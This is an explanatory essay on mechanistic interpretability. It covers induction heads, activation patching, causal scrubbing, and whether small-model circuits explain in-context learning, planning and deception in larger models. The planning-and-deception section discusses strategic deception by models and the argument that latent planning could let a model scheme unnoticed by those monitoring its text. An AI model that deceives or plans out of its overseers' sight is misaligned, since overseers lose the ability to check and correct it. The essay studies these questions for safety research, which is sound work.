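# Do small circuits such as induction heads explain planning and deception in large language models?

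## Circuits, complex behaviour and three questions about generalising

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers choose its architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numerical weights, and no one writes down what the finished network does with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by tracing how the network computes an output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

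The field's clearest successes are small circuits, groups of connected components that together produce one narrow behaviour. The best known centres on the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Safety researchers worry about much more complex behaviours, such as a model working towards a goal it does not state or misleading the people who test it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that their ultimate goal was to reverse-engineer frontier models with hundreds of layers, not just two-layer ones. It is hard to say how far the small results lead towards that goal, partly because asking whether they generalise involves more than one question.

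### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix maps each token to a vector. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps that follow. Each layer makes two additions to the stream, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer). With x for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step:

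x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 passes. Later passes can use the internal vectors at earlier positions as well as the words already written.

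Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. For position i, a head computes a query vector from the stream there and a key vector from the stream at every position j up to i. The dot products of the query with the keys, after scaling and a softmax, give weights a_ij that add up to one. The head then adds this sum to the stream at i:

Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

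The learned matrix W_OV determines what the head copies, and the weights a_ij determine where it copies from. Different parts of the network set the two, so researchers can study them separately. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, whose entries are called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), heads mainly route information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

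Because every component only adds to the stream, the final scores are a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. The embedding term comes from the path that bypasses all the layers, which Elhage and colleagues found helps to encode patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack". This breakdown makes a transformer easier to reverse-engineer than its size would suggest, but it shows only direct effects. A head that matters because a later head uses its output can have a term close to zero.

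### Circuits and causal tests

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are heads, MLP layers or smaller units, and its edges are the flows of information between them. Barez and colleagues note that some circuits are meant to account for a whole task, which researchers define by a set of prompts, while others account for a single prediction on a single prompt.

Either sort is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the running model. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers can set the contribution to zero, but this may push the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Yin and Steinhardt therefore replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

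Activation patching is a more precise method that uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of Ohio is". The researcher runs both and copies one component's activation from the Ohio run into the Texas run. If the answer moves from Austin towards Columbus, that component carried information about which state the prompt named. Testing every component this way takes a separate forward pass for each, so large studies usually use gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

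Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher adds, boosts or suppresses a chosen direction in the activations and observes how the output changes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered models from Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They took sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model had failed to continue with "an", and multiplied the internal signals for the coming word "accountant" by five. This made the correct article much more likely.

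Researchers usually use these interventions to show that a circuit is necessary (the behaviour fails without it) or sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces it). Neither result shows that the circuit is specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. Yet ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the models seem to need for almost anything. Showing that a circuit is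 necessary for a behaviour may therefore explain little about that behaviour in particular.

### Features and superposition

Li and Subramani's result partly reflects the choice of unit, since a whole MLP layer does many things at once. Many single neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one recognisable concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With a hundred neurons, there would be 4,950 such pairs. Superposition is the hypothesis that language models similarly store far more features than they have dimensions, along nearly perpendicular directions, which would explain why neurons are so hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis for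 large language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. To recover features, researchers train a second network to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. A circuit of features is therefore described in terms of the second network, and its accuracy depends on how well that network imitates the original.

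### From two layers to production models

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with at most two layers and no MLPs. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much later circuit research, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 117 million parameters. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, 1,024 heads and 7 billion parameters, and interpretability researchers use open models up to about ten times that size. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. The leading laboratories do not publish such figures for their 2026 production models.

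Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much harder it is to find circuits in larger models. From GPT-2 small to Llama 2 7B, the number of parameters grows about sixty-fold and the number of heads only seven-fold. But circuits consist of components that feed into one another, and the number of possible pairs of heads grows roughly fifty-fold. The choice of what to count as a component matters even more. Li and Subramani's models have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts individual MLP neurons.

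### Planning and strategic deception

Hanna and Ameisen define planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. A model can do this in writing, where people can read it. Latent planning, which is harder to interpret, relies on an unwritten internal representation of a future word or concept that causes the model both to produce it and to prepare the words before it. The definition requires causation because successful prediction doesn't establish planning. Researchers can often predict a model's later output with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations, but a probe could also predict the output of a network that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and does no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise separates "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can detect, from sites that patching shows to be causally active.

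A model meets this definition if it writes "an" because "accountant" is coming next, which is far less demanding than pursuing a hidden objective through a week of software work. Hanna and Ameisen still connect the two, arguing that planning without written traces could let a model scheme unnoticed by those who monitor its text.

Strategic deception is output that a model produces to cause a false belief because the false belief serves a goal. This definition follows one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for such behaviour, whose version also requires the attempt to be systematic. The definition excludes much of what people call lying. Suppose a customer-service model denies that a product has a fault. It may have outdated information, have made the answer up, be repeating its operator's script, or be protecting a sales target at the customer's expense. Only the last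 is strategic deception, and the wording can be the same in all four cases. Telling them apart requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that for current models the facts may not even settle which claims are true.

Pattern completion raises none of these problems. Olsson and colleagues could define an induction head by its behaviour on a random string of tokens repeated once, where the prompt alone fixes the right continuation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, holds that induction heads make such good research objects partly because their definition refers to tokens, the units on which the model operates, rather than to an abstract human concept. Deception is such a concept, and the Alignment Forum post *a problem to solve before building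 a deception detector* argues that researchers must still link descriptions in terms of intentions to descriptions in terms of mechanisms before interpretability can help with it.

Patching requires a second prompt that removes the behaviour and leaves everything else unchanged. Changing one token is enough for a repeated pattern, but a deceptive episode would need an honest counterpart with the same facts and request but a different aim. It is not obvious how to write such a prompt or how to check that it worked. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods of finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token, and that summarising the computation behind behaviour spread over many tokens remains difficult. A deception that develops over 2,000 tokens involves 2,000 forward passes, each with its own graph, and the decisive step may not occur in the pass that produces the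 false statement.

### What "does it generalise?" runs together

Asking whether a small-model circuit generalises can mean asking whether the same circuit recurs in larger models. Heads can't be matched across models by their number within a layer, because that numbering is arbitrary. Trott distinguishes correspondence in function, in the time at which components form during training, in position, in their relations to other components, and in the region of weight space they occupy. Components can correspond in some of these ways but not others. He traced heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of open research models, using nine training runs at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Such heads tended to emerge after about 2 billion tokens of training whatever the size of the model, but their position varied considerably more than their timing.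 For the field as a whole, Barez and colleagues see decent support for the claim that different models arrive at similar algorithms, and less for the claim that their internal representations converge.

Finding a small model's circuit in a larger model does not show that the circuit produces the larger model's more complex behaviour. The circuit may contribute little to that behaviour, because a network with a thousand heads can have several mechanisms for the same task, whereas a two-layer network has few ways to use its context. Establishing the circuit's role requires intervening in the larger model and measuring the effect on the complex behaviour itself.

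Another question is whether the methods that found the circuit still work. Some come to need a lot of compute. *Where's the Plan?* describes training the auxiliary networks behind feature circuits as effectively a second training run. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) sets out, and then partly disputes, the common expectation that larger models spread a computation over more components and so resist ablation. If that expectation is right, failing to find a circuit in a large model could mean either that the circuit is absent or that the method has stopped working.

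Yin and Steinhardt's study shows that the answers to these questions can differ. They found induction heads in all 12 models they examined, which ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They then measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a handful of worked examples in the prompt, which many researchers had attributed to induction heads. In the models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Function vector heads encode which task the examples demonstrate, and ablating them reduced accuracy substantially. So the circuit recurred and the methods worked at every size in the study, but in the larger models the circuit did not account for few-shot accuracy.

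## How an induction head works and how completely it is understood

Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in all 12 of their models with a simple behavioural test. Elhage and colleagues explained how such a head works by studying two-layer models, where the circuit needs one attention head in each layer. Later experiments showed that even in networks of that size, the heads use more information than the standard description includes.

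### The two heads

Suppose a story has mentioned Mr Dursley, and the tokenizer splits his surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". Some sentences later the text reads "Mrs Durs", and the model has to predict the next token. An induction head makes "ley" more likely, because "ley" followed "urs" earlier in the story. In general, an induction head completes the pattern A B … A with B.

The circuit starts with a previous-token head in the first layer. At every position, whether or not the text repeats, this head attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the residual stream. After the first layer, the stream at the earlier "ley" therefore contains the information that the current token is "ley" and the previous one was "urs".

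The induction head is in the second layer. At the latest "urs", its query represents the current token. The key at each position represents the token before it, so the key at the earlier "ley" represents "urs". The query matches that key, so the head attends to the earlier "ley". This is the token to copy, so the circuit needs no extra step to move from the earlier "urs" to the token after it. The head then raises the logit of "ley", which is the token's score before the final softmax.

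If the current token has not occurred before, the head mostly attends to a special token at the start of the text. The vector it copies from there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

### Where to attend and what to copy

Two matrices describe the head. With x_i for the residual stream at position i, and leaving out a scaling factor, the match score between positions i and j and the resulting attention weight are:

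s_ij = x_i · W_QK · x_jᵀ

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k≤i exp(s_ik)

W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The other matrix is W_OV, which determines what the head copies.

The previous-token head matters because it changes what x_j contains. Write e(t) for the embedding of token t and W_prev for the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. Ignoring the other first-layer heads, the stream that reaches the second layer is roughly:

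x_j ≈ e(t_j) + e(t_j−1) · W_prev

Substituting this into the match score gives a sum of several terms. The one that produces induction is:

e(t_i) · W_QK · W_prevᵀ · e(t_j−1)ᵀ

This term compares the current token with the token before token j. In an induction head, training has made the term large when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another.

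For copying, let W_U be the unembedding matrix. When the head attends fully to position j, the token there changes the logits by:

e(t_j) · W_OV · W_U

This is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. If the head copies, the number for t_j should be among the largest.

How much attention an induction head pays to the right position depends on the size of the match score, because the softmax compares that score with the scores of all other positions. Suppose a head can attend to 100 positions, with a score of 8 at the right one and 0 at the other 99. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the right position receives 2,981 / (2,981 + 99), or about 97% of the attention. With a score of 4 it receives only 54.6 / (54.6 + 99), or about 36%, and the rest of the head's output is a blend of 99 irrelevant tokens. Longer texts need higher scores. Among 10,000 positions, a score of 8 gives the right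 one only about 23%, and it needs a score of about 12.6 to get 97%. If the current token has occurred twice before with different successors, and both successors score 8, each gets about 49% in the 100-position case and the head promotes both.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position j depends only on the token at j and perhaps on its position, so it contains no information about the preceding token. A head therefore cannot tell a "ley" that followed "urs" from any other "ley", whatever its W_QK.

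Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model without MLPs amounts to a table of token pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current one together change the probability of the next. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, raising the probability of tokens that had already appeared. But they copied a token only where the current token could plausibly precede it, according to statistics learned in training. They would therefore fail to complete an invented surname if its pieces had never occurred together in the training data.

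The one-layer scheme also produces characteristic errors. One matrix determines where each head attends and another determines what it promotes, so the head cannot represent every three-way combination separately. A head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

According to Olsson and colleagues, an induction head's rule applies whatever A and B are. The head therefore needs no stored list of plausible pairs and can work on text unlike anything in the training data. It only requires that patterns early in the text continue to hold later on.

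Two layers can also form an induction head in another way. A first-layer head at the latest A can attend to the earlier A and copy its position number, which the second head can then use in its query to attend to the next position. According to *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of the circuit, such heads seem to form less easily, and some architectures rule them out by keeping position information out of the residual stream. The possibility still matters when comparing models, because two heads could behave identically on repeated text but find the right position in different ways.

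### The test on repeated random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of the theory because a model might predict "ley" just from having seen the name Dursley thousands of times. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Word statistics don't help predict such a sequence, but the supposed induction heads still attended to the tokens that were about to recur.

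Olsson and colleagues turned this test into a definition. An induction head is any head that shows two properties on a repeated random sequence:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to earlier tokens whose predecessors match the current token or the most recent few.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Researchers usually measure prefix matching as an average attention weight, often called the induction score. For a random sequence of n tokens shown twice, the token to copy lies n − 1 positions back from the current one, so the score is:

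(1/n) · Σ a_i,i−n+1, summed over the positions i in the second copy

A perfect head scores 1. With n = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01. A separate copying score measures how much the head's output raises the correct token's logit relative to the others.

This definition does not mention a previous-token head or any other part of the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues chose it because analysing weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. Variengien (2023) reports in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that many people confuse the definition with the mechanism and believe that researchers have worked out the mechanism in large models. He calls it overly optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its activity on random tokens alone. Elhage and colleagues wrote that large models contain many induction heads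 built on the same connection to a previous-token head, but a high induction score does not show that a particular head has this connection. Researchers would have to trace it separately.

Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism directly in the weights of the two-layer model. They multiplied out the matrix that maps each token to its effect on the logits and computed its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some group of tokens raises its own logits, as copying requires, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They did the same for the matrix that matches the current token with predecessors. The eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive for all the induction heads. They admitted that this isn't proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens that it supposedly copies.

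### How much the two-head account explains

A software bug at first hid part of the circuit in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. Their original diagram showed the induction heads drawing on a single first-layer head. Co-author Chris Olah later explained that their code had computed the wrong quantity, which responded strongly to the connection they expected and filtered out others. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

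Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much the simple account leaves out. Their test, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), requires a precise hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each part computes. The test replaces the activation of each supposedly irrelevant part with that part's activation on a randomly chosen other text. It also swaps the activations of the parts that are supposed to matter, but only between inputs that agree on the property the part is supposed to compute. For example, if a unit is supposed to detect whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable. The algorithm works back from the output to the input and makes all the permitted swaps together. If the hypothesis is complete, the model's loss, its average prediction error, should not change.

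The researchers swapped activations instead of setting them to zero because they wanted to test whether a component carries relevant information. Zeroing a component tests whether the model can do without it. For example, a network might learn to use a backup module whenever the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main module would then do little damage and make it look useless, but substituting its output from an unrelated text would show that the network relies on it.

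They applied the test to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Two of the heads appeared to be induction heads, and one was a previous-token head. They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens where induction tends to predict better than word-pair statistics do. Replacing the output of both induction heads with their output on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that the model recovers when the induction heads receive only the information the hypothesis allows.

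The simple hypothesis, following the description above, was that queries come only from the current token's embedding, keys only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back, and values only from the attended token's embedding. With all three restrictions, the model recovered 35% of the gap. The researchers then loosened the hypothesis step by step. The table shows the share recovered when they tested the queries, keys and values separately and together.

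| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus matching on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus a correction for three heads that attend to repeats of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Plus exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

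The correction in the fourth row is for heads that attend from a token to every earlier copy of it, for example from one "Democratic" to all the earlier ones. In the first layer, all these positions contain the same embedding, so the output is nearly the same as if the head had attended only to the current token. The exceptions in the last row occur because the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. It behaves differently after "a", "an" and certain quotation marks, and at full stops and the word "to". A looser hypothesis, which left all these heads untouched, recovered 91% but was less specific about what they do.

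In every row, the joint figure is within about two percentage points of the product of the three separate ones, so modest gaps in three parts of an explanation can combine into a large gap in the whole. The queries were the weakest part of the simple account. The real heads match on more than one token, and they use a version of the current token that the first layer has already transformed. The refined hypothesis still describes heads that perform induction by finding an earlier match and copying what came next, but they find the match in a more complicated way than the two-head circuit suggests.

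It's less clear how bad 35% is. The score can go below zero or above 100%, so it isn't a true fraction. Some of the researchers behind the induction-head work were asked to guess the result beforehand and came close, so they evidently hadn't thought the simple account was complete. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the test, concluded that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. But some months later, in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, he wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. He wanted to judge lower-scoring explanations by whether they help with some further task, such as constructing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes.

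Even a high score is limited evidence for an explanation, because the test cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. The test can also overrate an explanation that ignores components working against the behaviour, because scrambling those components may improve the model's performance on the chosen examples. The 89% applies to one small model on a selected set of tokens, where it shows that a fairly specific account of induction captures most of what the two heads contribute.

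### Whether induction heads do only induction

The researchers chose tokens on which induction helps, so their experiment could not show what the same heads do on other tokens. Olah and one of the researchers discussed this limitation. The critic argued that the published mechanism describes what the heads do on one kind of text, and that they also do an unknown amount of other work by other means.

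Olah moderately disagreed. He thought most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, though some might have secondary functions in superposition. He distinguished a component that does several unrelated things from one whose single function researchers have described imprecisely. For example, if a neuron thought to detect golden retrievers turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds, the theory was wrong, but the neuron still does one thing. He thought the scrubbing results similarly refined the description of what induction heads do. He said his team had always expected some heads to match on longer sequences, and Elhage and colleagues had called the two-head version minimal. The critic accepted that the scrubbing results were not evidence about whether the heads have other functions.

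Olah's positive evidence came from looking at how these heads behave on many random examples of text, which he said he had not done very rigorously. He also argued that "mostly" is good enough for many purposes, because a head's minor functions will interfere only slightly with an analysis of its main one.

The critic's side has more support in larger models. Olsson and colleagues themselves reported heads that pass the induction test but also track corresponding words across translations of a sentence, even where the word order differs. Variengien points to four of the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All four are in the top tenth on both the prefix-matching and copying scores, yet they have different jobs. Two copy the answer, "Mary", to the output, and the other two supply information to the copying heads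 through an intermediate set of heads. He suspects that some heads process natural text in complicated ways and fall back on induction when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use. In later experiments on GPT-2 small, he and his colleagues also found the opposite problem, heads that depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads.

Olah has a similar worry about narrow test sets. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and found several promising explanations. They failed when he returned to the full range of text, where many of the components were mainly doing other things. Random tokens are also a narrow test set. Tests on them give good evidence that a head can perform induction, but much weaker evidence about how much of what it does on ordinary text is induction.

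### What made this circuit easy to find

Researchers found the induction head early, when they had few tools and could say little about MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Several properties of the circuit helped researchers find it, and other circuits may lack these properties.

Almost any passage of text contains repetition, such as recurring names, technical terms, quoted phrases or lines of code. Olah's critic granted that induction applies to a far wider range of text than a task like completing the sentence about Mary and John. Someone browsing attention patterns would not notice a behaviour that appears once in a million documents.

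Induction also lowers the training loss, because copying from an earlier match often improves the prediction of the next token. In the Redwood model, disrupting two heads out of 16 raised the loss on the selected tokens by a third. Training therefore strongly favours the circuit, and researchers can detect its removal as a rise in the loss that training minimises.

The definition also helps because, as Trott argued, it refers to tokens. A few lines of code can check whether a token has occurred before, and what followed it, without any judgement about meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) shows that this advantage is easily lost. Translating "pommes de terre" as "potatoes" is also a kind of copying, but the French phrase can take four tokens and the English word two, so it's unclear how a head that copies token by token could do it. The paper proposes that models have a second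 route for copying, alongside token-level induction heads.

Finally, researchers can test induction on repeated sequences of random tokens. They can generate as many as they like and know the correct continuation each time. Because the tokens are random, a model has almost no way to predict that continuation except induction. Unrepeated random sequences serve as a control. These tests let researchers search automatically for induction heads in models whose weights nobody had reverse-engineered, including models much larger than the one in which Elhage and colleagues had traced the mechanism.

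## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they copy random tokens, but their main proposal was that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning means getting better at a task or text from what is in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, a model might read a few English words with their French translations and then translate the next word correctly. If the proposal were right, a circuit from a two-layer model would explain one of the most useful abilities of much larger models. Later researchers tested the proposal directly, and their answers depended heavily on how they measured in-context learning.

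### Two measures

One measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, which depends on worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier a text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it. With L(i) for the average loss on the i-th token, the measure is:

token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

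They preferred this measure because it covers everything a model learns from its context and does not depend on a choice of tasks. They accepted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour, but assumed that overall loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. Much of the later disagreement is about that assumption.

### Six arguments for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Their first argument was about timing. After a model had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, its token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, never improved much. But both changes could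 have a common cause. Models may learn during this period to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction possible along with other mechanisms.

They therefore changed the architecture so that induction no longer needed two layers. In these "smeared key" models, the key at each position is a blend of two ordinary keys:

k′_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_j−1

The model learns α during training, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This change lets a head match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier head. One-layer models with the change showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they did without it. This suggests that induction is enough to produce a large improvement, though bigger models might add other mechanisms.

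The ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because an MLP layer may depend on several heads at once. There were no such ablations for the full-scale models. The compute needed for a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large takes about 21 times as much compute to test.

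For large models, the researchers relied partly on examples. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. At the colons, one induction head directed about 65% of its attention to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category. It could skip a line that shared a word but belonged to a different category. The same head scored 0.94 on the narrower test of prefix matching on random tokens, so a head that passes that test can also match more abstract patterns. The researchers conjectured that large models contain many such "fuzzy" induction heads.

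Another argument started from the mechanism, which looks up a similar earlier case and predicts what followed. This should work better as the context grows, because there are more cases to choose from, and it could work on abstract representations as well as tokens. The last argument was that large models resemble small ones on all the measurements, so the simplest explanation is that they use the same mechanism.

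Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims strong and causal. For large models, they rated it medium for both claims, correlational and mechanistic for the first and only correlational for the second. The table gives their grades for the second claim.

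| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| The heads also match abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
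| The mechanism should improve prediction | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades only one line of evidence about large models above "weak", which is that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves. This evidence is also less detailed for large models than for small ones, because the study had about 15 snapshots of each large model's training and 200 of each small model's.

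### Extrapolating from small to large

Proponents of the argument from continuity can fairly ask sceptics where the mechanism changes as models grow, and why none of the measurements show a change. Sceptics could reply that the measurements could not have detected one. The token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer models to the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict tokens better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, and the measure only begins at token 50. If a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one get the same score, the score does not measure what makes the larger model better at using a prompt. A new mechanism for few-shot tasks could therefore appear in larger models without changing the score.

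Olsson and colleagues saw part of this problem. They noted that reducing the loss by 0.4 nats is probably harder for a model that already predicts well, so the mechanisms could change while the score stayed the same. The alternative they found most compelling was that large models have room for many kinds of heads that build on the output of earlier heads, and that above some size these might together contribute more than induction heads do. They thought extrapolating across many orders of magnitude required caution.

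### Few-shot tests on larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two larger open models, Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters) and InternLM2-20B (20 billion), and measured few-shot accuracy directly. They ranked the heads by prefix matching, replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

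In one task, models had to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. After ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Removing 1% of its heads at random reduced this to 85.9%, but removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced it to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. InternLM2-20B fell from 88.1% to 86.9% when random heads were removed and to 73.4% when induction heads were removed.

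One study measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks over a prompt with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of this benefit on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%. On sentiment classification, the model without its top induction heads did worse with ten examples than with none. One of the tasks, hate speech detection, did not show this pattern in Llama-3-8B.

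The researchers also kept the heads in place and only blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the letter-pair task fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they removed the heads. They concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but accepted that other mechanisms might contribute.

These results seemed to confirm the original claim on the measure most people care about, in models with up to 20 billion parameters. But the experiments did not test whether the heads with high induction scores also did something else.

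### Function vector heads

Heads with high induction scores might also encode the task, as function vector heads do. Yin and Steinhardt identified function vector heads with a causal test. Suppose the task is to give antonyms. They ran a model on many prompts with correct antonym pairs and averaged each head's output. They then shuffled the answers, so that a prompt might pair "hot" with "short" and "tall" with "cold", and the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they replaced one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the correct prompts. The head's function vector score is the resulting change in how strongly the model predicts the right answer:

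S_FV = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā_t is the head's average output on task t, and f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y. A high score means that the head's output can indicate to the rest of the model which task to perform even when the examples cannot.

As a further check, they added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads and inserted the sum into the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most models, this recovered most of the accuracy lost through shuffling.

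Yin and Steinhardt compared the two types of head in their 12 models by taking the top 2% of heads on each score, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest models. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. But the scores were correlated: in most models, the typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score. A researcher who selects heads by induction score will therefore tend to include some that also carry information about the task.

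### Removing each kind separately

At first, Yin and Steinhardt ignored this correlation and removed between 1% and 20% of heads, ranked by each score. Removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads, consistent with Crosbie and Shutova's result. The two effects became more similar as Yin and Steinhardt removed more heads, partly because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

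They then repeated the ablations, but when they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score. When they removed function vector heads, they likewise skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score. To keep the test fair, they scored the function vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

With this rule, the extra damage from removing induction heads largely disappeared in models above 1 billion parameters, but the damage from removing function vector heads did not. The gap between the two widened with model size. Most of the damage in the first experiment had apparently come from heads that scored high on both measures.

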